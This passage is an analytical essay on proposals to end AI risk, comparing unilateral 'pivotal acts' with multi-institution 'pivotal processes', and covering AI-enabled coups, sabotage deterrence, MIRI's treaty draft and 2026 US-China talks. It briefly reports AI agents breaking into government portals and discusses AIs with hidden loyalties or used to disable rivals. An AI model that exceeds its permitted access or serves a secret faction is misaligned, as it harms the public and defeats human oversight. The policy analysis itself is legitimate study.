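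Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions bring about an equally large change in steps. In his example, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure and gains a network of pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one company imposed all this, it would be performing a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some firms might design the emitters, others might build them, and each state might decide whether to install them on its own territory.

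He admits that this is harder to organise and that humanity might fail. He still considers it safer, because the world changes piece by piece and nobody has to wonder whether one laboratory is about to change everything at once.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether "more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could break into it, even by exploiting flaws in the chips. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to a country that refused. He also asked whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and whether the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are frightening, whereas a vague proposal can sound gentle because nobody has filled in the details.

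The immune system still needs somebody to inspect private computers and deal with countries that refuse, so dividing the work among many institutions changes who has to agree first but doesn't remove the coercion. States already accept foreign inspectors at nuclear sites under treaties they signed, and most people see that differently from a company breaking into the same sites. A staged process also lets the participants stop after a stage that goes badly.

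### Do demonstrations persuade governments?

Critch hopes that companies can win support for regulation by showing influential outsiders what AI can do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted this because of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Everyone understands what a plague is, no giant industry depends on the research, and scientists had demonstrated the danger, yet the world hadn't banned it. He doubted that governments would do better with AI, where the worst problems are hard to see and there is a great deal of money to be made. Yudkowsky thought it sounded obviously impossible for humanity to develop the emergency equipment Critch wants, and suggested getting gain-of-function research banned first, as a vastly simpler job. Another commenter pointed out that an impressive demonstration also advertises the technology.

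It's a good question, but one example can't support such a strong conclusion. The United States did pause funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017. Governments may also have had less to fear from the research than from AI. One participant in the later debate observed that Covid was terrible for people but left most states relatively stronger. Another mentioned that the US government had already begun a costly policy of denying advanced AI chips to China, and said they knew of no policy on that scale in virology.

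A year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his prediction, since the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI research. He still didn't expect a ban. The virology example has changed as well. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump as preparing to crack down on risky virus research after Covid. Governments can therefore turn against dangerous research, but in this case it took a pandemic and several years of argument.

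### Which plan has better odds?

Wentworth's more basic objection was that Critch lists the costs of aiming for a unilateral act but never compares its chances of success with those of the alternative. Wentworth thought that aiming for one made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act in isolation, ignoring the fear and panic that preparing for it would cause.

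Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between them. Suppose a unilateral plan works 10% of the time and a multilateral one 1% of the time, but the unilateral plan frightens rivals, which halves the world's chance of surviving if the plan fails. If a plan works with probability *s*, and the world survives with probability *b* if the plan fails, the overall chance of survival is *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

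| Chance of surviving if no plan works and nobody has frightened the rivals | Survival with the unilateral plan | Survival with the multilateral plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 50.5% |

The unilateral plan is ten times as likely to work in every row, but it is the better choice only in the first. People have little to lose by frightening everyone if they think humanity is almost certainly doomed, but a lot to lose if they are moderately hopeful. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts may therefore be about how bad the default outcome is, which neither side can settle by describing how companies behave.

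### Keeping the option open

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed research on pivotal processes but objected to the suggestion that people should treat talk of pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act should want people to have thought about it carefully beforehand, because otherwise humanity loses in all those cases.

He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". An action may be less likely to *cause* a disaster, or less likely to be *followed* by one. Early in the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held back tests for the virus, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by creating a shortage. Similarly, adding committees and partners to an AI project makes the project itself less likely to destroy the world. But careful developers are probably slower than careless ones already, and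 any further delay gives the careless ones more time. Bensinger also worried that if a plan had enough participants and stages, nobody would notice that its central step doesn't work.

His own favourite example, which resembles the fifty uploads, was milder than melting GPUs. Fast copies of the best thinkers would track AI progress and intervene only where something dangerous was about to happen.

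Most of Bensinger's argument is compatible with Critch's. The harms Critch lists come mainly from companies that intend to carry out a pivotal act, and a scholar can compare scenarios in public without recruiting anyone for one. The distinction is harder to maintain when scholars advise the companies, as some do.

One commenter took a middle position, arguing that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer that happens to be able to carry one out should do so. The commenter thought this needn't speed up the race, since good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. But in practice, developers don't agree on who the good people are. It also takes only one developer wrongly believing that its AI is safe enough to use to cause a disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of making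 this mistake, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will.

Others suggested trying governments first and keeping the unilateral act as a backup. The owners would then have to decide when persuasion had failed. They would probably find out too late if they waited for proof, but deciding without it could easily lead them to treat the backup as their main plan.

### Heroic steps and small ones

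The researcher Jan Kulveit would prefer to drop the concept of a pivotal act. In the discussion under *pivotal acts means something specific*, he argued that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and encourages people to imagine heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe through many changes throughout the system, rather than one strong intervention. They add layers of defence so that a single failure doesn't spread. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but nobody would design a safety policy around that.

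He would look for forces that push in a good direction and strengthen them. Profit is one candidate, since developers may want some kinds of alignment anyway because aligned systems work better. He doesn't claim that the profit incentive is enough. A related post, *continuity assumptions*, describes the way of thinking he opposes. People who think this way divide AIs into weak ones that can't help and strong ones that kill you by default, and divide actions into weak and pivotal. They assume that little of what anyone learns about one category will hold for the other.

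A reply under the first post objected that "complex systems improve gradually" is a rule of thumb about other things, that AGI is new, and that anyone who relies on the rule in the one case where it fails will die. The same person thought that plans without concrete events feel hopeful mainly because nobody has had to face their difficulties. Another participant added that many vaguely helpful plans don't end the acute risk period even when combined.

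If five independent safeguards each stop 80% of dangerous projects, only about one project in 3,000 gets past them all. But after a thousand attempts, there is a 27% chance that at least one has succeeded, and that chance rises with each further attempt. Nuclear safeguards are also good largely because engineers have been able to learn from accidents. Kulveit's approach is therefore strongest if AI causes serious but survivable failures first, whereas on Yudkowsky's assumptions nobody learns from the failure that matters most.

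### Who may decide for everyone?

Whoever carries out a pivotal act makes a decision for eight billion people, most of whom have not been consulted. Critics say that "ending the acute risk period" is a euphemism for imposing your will on others with a superintelligent weapon. Defenders answer that some versions attack nobody. For example, an AI could help to upload human brains, and the uploads could then persuade the world to hold back, without deception or threats. But even then, a small group would gain far more power than anyone else, and the rest of the world would have to hope that the group used only persuasion.

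*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why this is dangerous. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could replace them. The paper warns of AI workforces that are loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. It recommends rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access among several bodies that can check one another.

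A company that orders its AGI to disable every rival has an obedient AI workforce and exclusive access to it, so it already meets two of these conditions. The remedies would also make the order harder to carry out. If developers train an AI to refuse to help with a coup, it will probably refuse this order too, and if several bodies share control of the AI, one of them can veto the act.

A pivotal act is intended to remove a danger, whereas a seizure of power is intended to take control. Outsiders can't verify intentions, though, and people who have just acquired enormous power may change theirs. Outsiders can check whether a public body authorised the act, whether anybody can halt it, and when the group has to give the power back. Goertzel's AI nanny did have a deadline, although it was 200 years away. A company's secret plan offers no such assurance, but announcing the plan would give others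 a chance to stop it.

Authorisation by one government doesn't solve the problem either. If the US government approved an attack on Chinese data centres, the Chinese government would see it as an act of war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might not wait for the attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state's bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage by its rivals. The rivals would have reason to stop the project because the state could use its AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training, and go as far as cyberattacks on power supplies or missile strikes on data centres. The three call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*,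 by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

If they are right, planning a pivotal act is likely to get the planners attacked before they finish. The planners would then have a strong reason to hide their plans, and hiding them would remove any chance of outside approval.

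The proposal is another reason to doubt Yudkowsky's premise that humans can't stop AI projects without AGI. Armies and intelligence agencies can damage a large data centre today because it is a huge building with an enormous electricity supply. This works only as long as dangerous training needs such buildings, since hackers and missiles are much less use against somebody who can train a lethal system on a few racks of equipment in an ordinary office. The attackers also have to judge correctly when a rival is getting close, and a mistaken strike between nuclear powers could itself be a catastrophe. Deterrence might allow more time to reach an agreement, but it doesn't provide a plan for using that time.

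### MIRI turns to a treaty

In 2017, MIRI proposed aiming for a minimal aligned AGI that could end the acute risk period. It has since lost confidence that anyone could align the AI that a pivotal act needs, and it now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still predicts catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

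At least one defender of pivotal acts has made the same shift. This person's main idea used to be using an aligned AGI to upload people, but they now think alignment is too difficult for that. They favour international bans, followed by research on human enhancement until a later generation can handle the problem.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips to check that members comply, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI applications that are safe.

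The agreement has to cover research because better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. Suppose the limit on training starts at a thousandth of the dangerous amount of computing power, and better methods cut the dangerous amount by two-thirds every year. The safety margin would be gone in a little over six years, even if nobody broke the rules.

Yudkowsky's questions to Critch apply to this plan too, and MIRI has tried to answer some of them. Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and gives historical examples of former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. This framing is at least open about the coercion. Critch asked for a change that many institutions make together, and MIRI now proposes one, though its plan is more centralised than the immune system he proposed and relies on military power.

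The obstacle is political. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the conference version of the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't yet exist. MIRI says in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of both houses of Congress have asked it for concrete proposals, and admits that its staff aren't policy experts.

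The agreement is meant to last until AI development can proceed without the risks. It would be a pivotal process in the full sense if it lasted that long, but only a delay if it lapsed after ten years with alignment still unsolved. What people do in the meantime therefore matters, and work on human enhancement, which the defender suggested above, has hardly started. When somebody asked whether anyone was working on it, one answer was a $20,000 grant for software to predict intelligence from genetic data, though the funder expected almost no correlation between the predictions and people's actual IQs.

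### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Events this year came close to testing Critch's theory. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. These incidents were at least as vivid as any demonstration a company could have staged for influential outsiders.

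Some developers responded by asking for a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, but that slows the company only if somebody acts on their findings. Industry coordination would do more to slow development, but it depends on competitors who haven't committed to it.

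The US and Chinese governments also agreed in September to hold regular talks, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. It is Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese version of the announcement uses "AI". The two versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. Under both, the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

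Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share how they test advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation on the same day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI.

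Meanwhile, the contest over chips worsened. The US had tightened its export restrictions days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

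None of this is a pivotal process yet. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might catch a dangerous model. But both governments can still let their companies train whatever they like, and neither has offered to let the other check. The export restrictions are the only measure that limits computing power, and they apply to just one side, which gives it a reason to build its own chips.

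Critch could fairly say that processes start like this. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that same summer. But they didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. If an AI agreement took nine years, too many people might already be able to build what it was meant to prevent.
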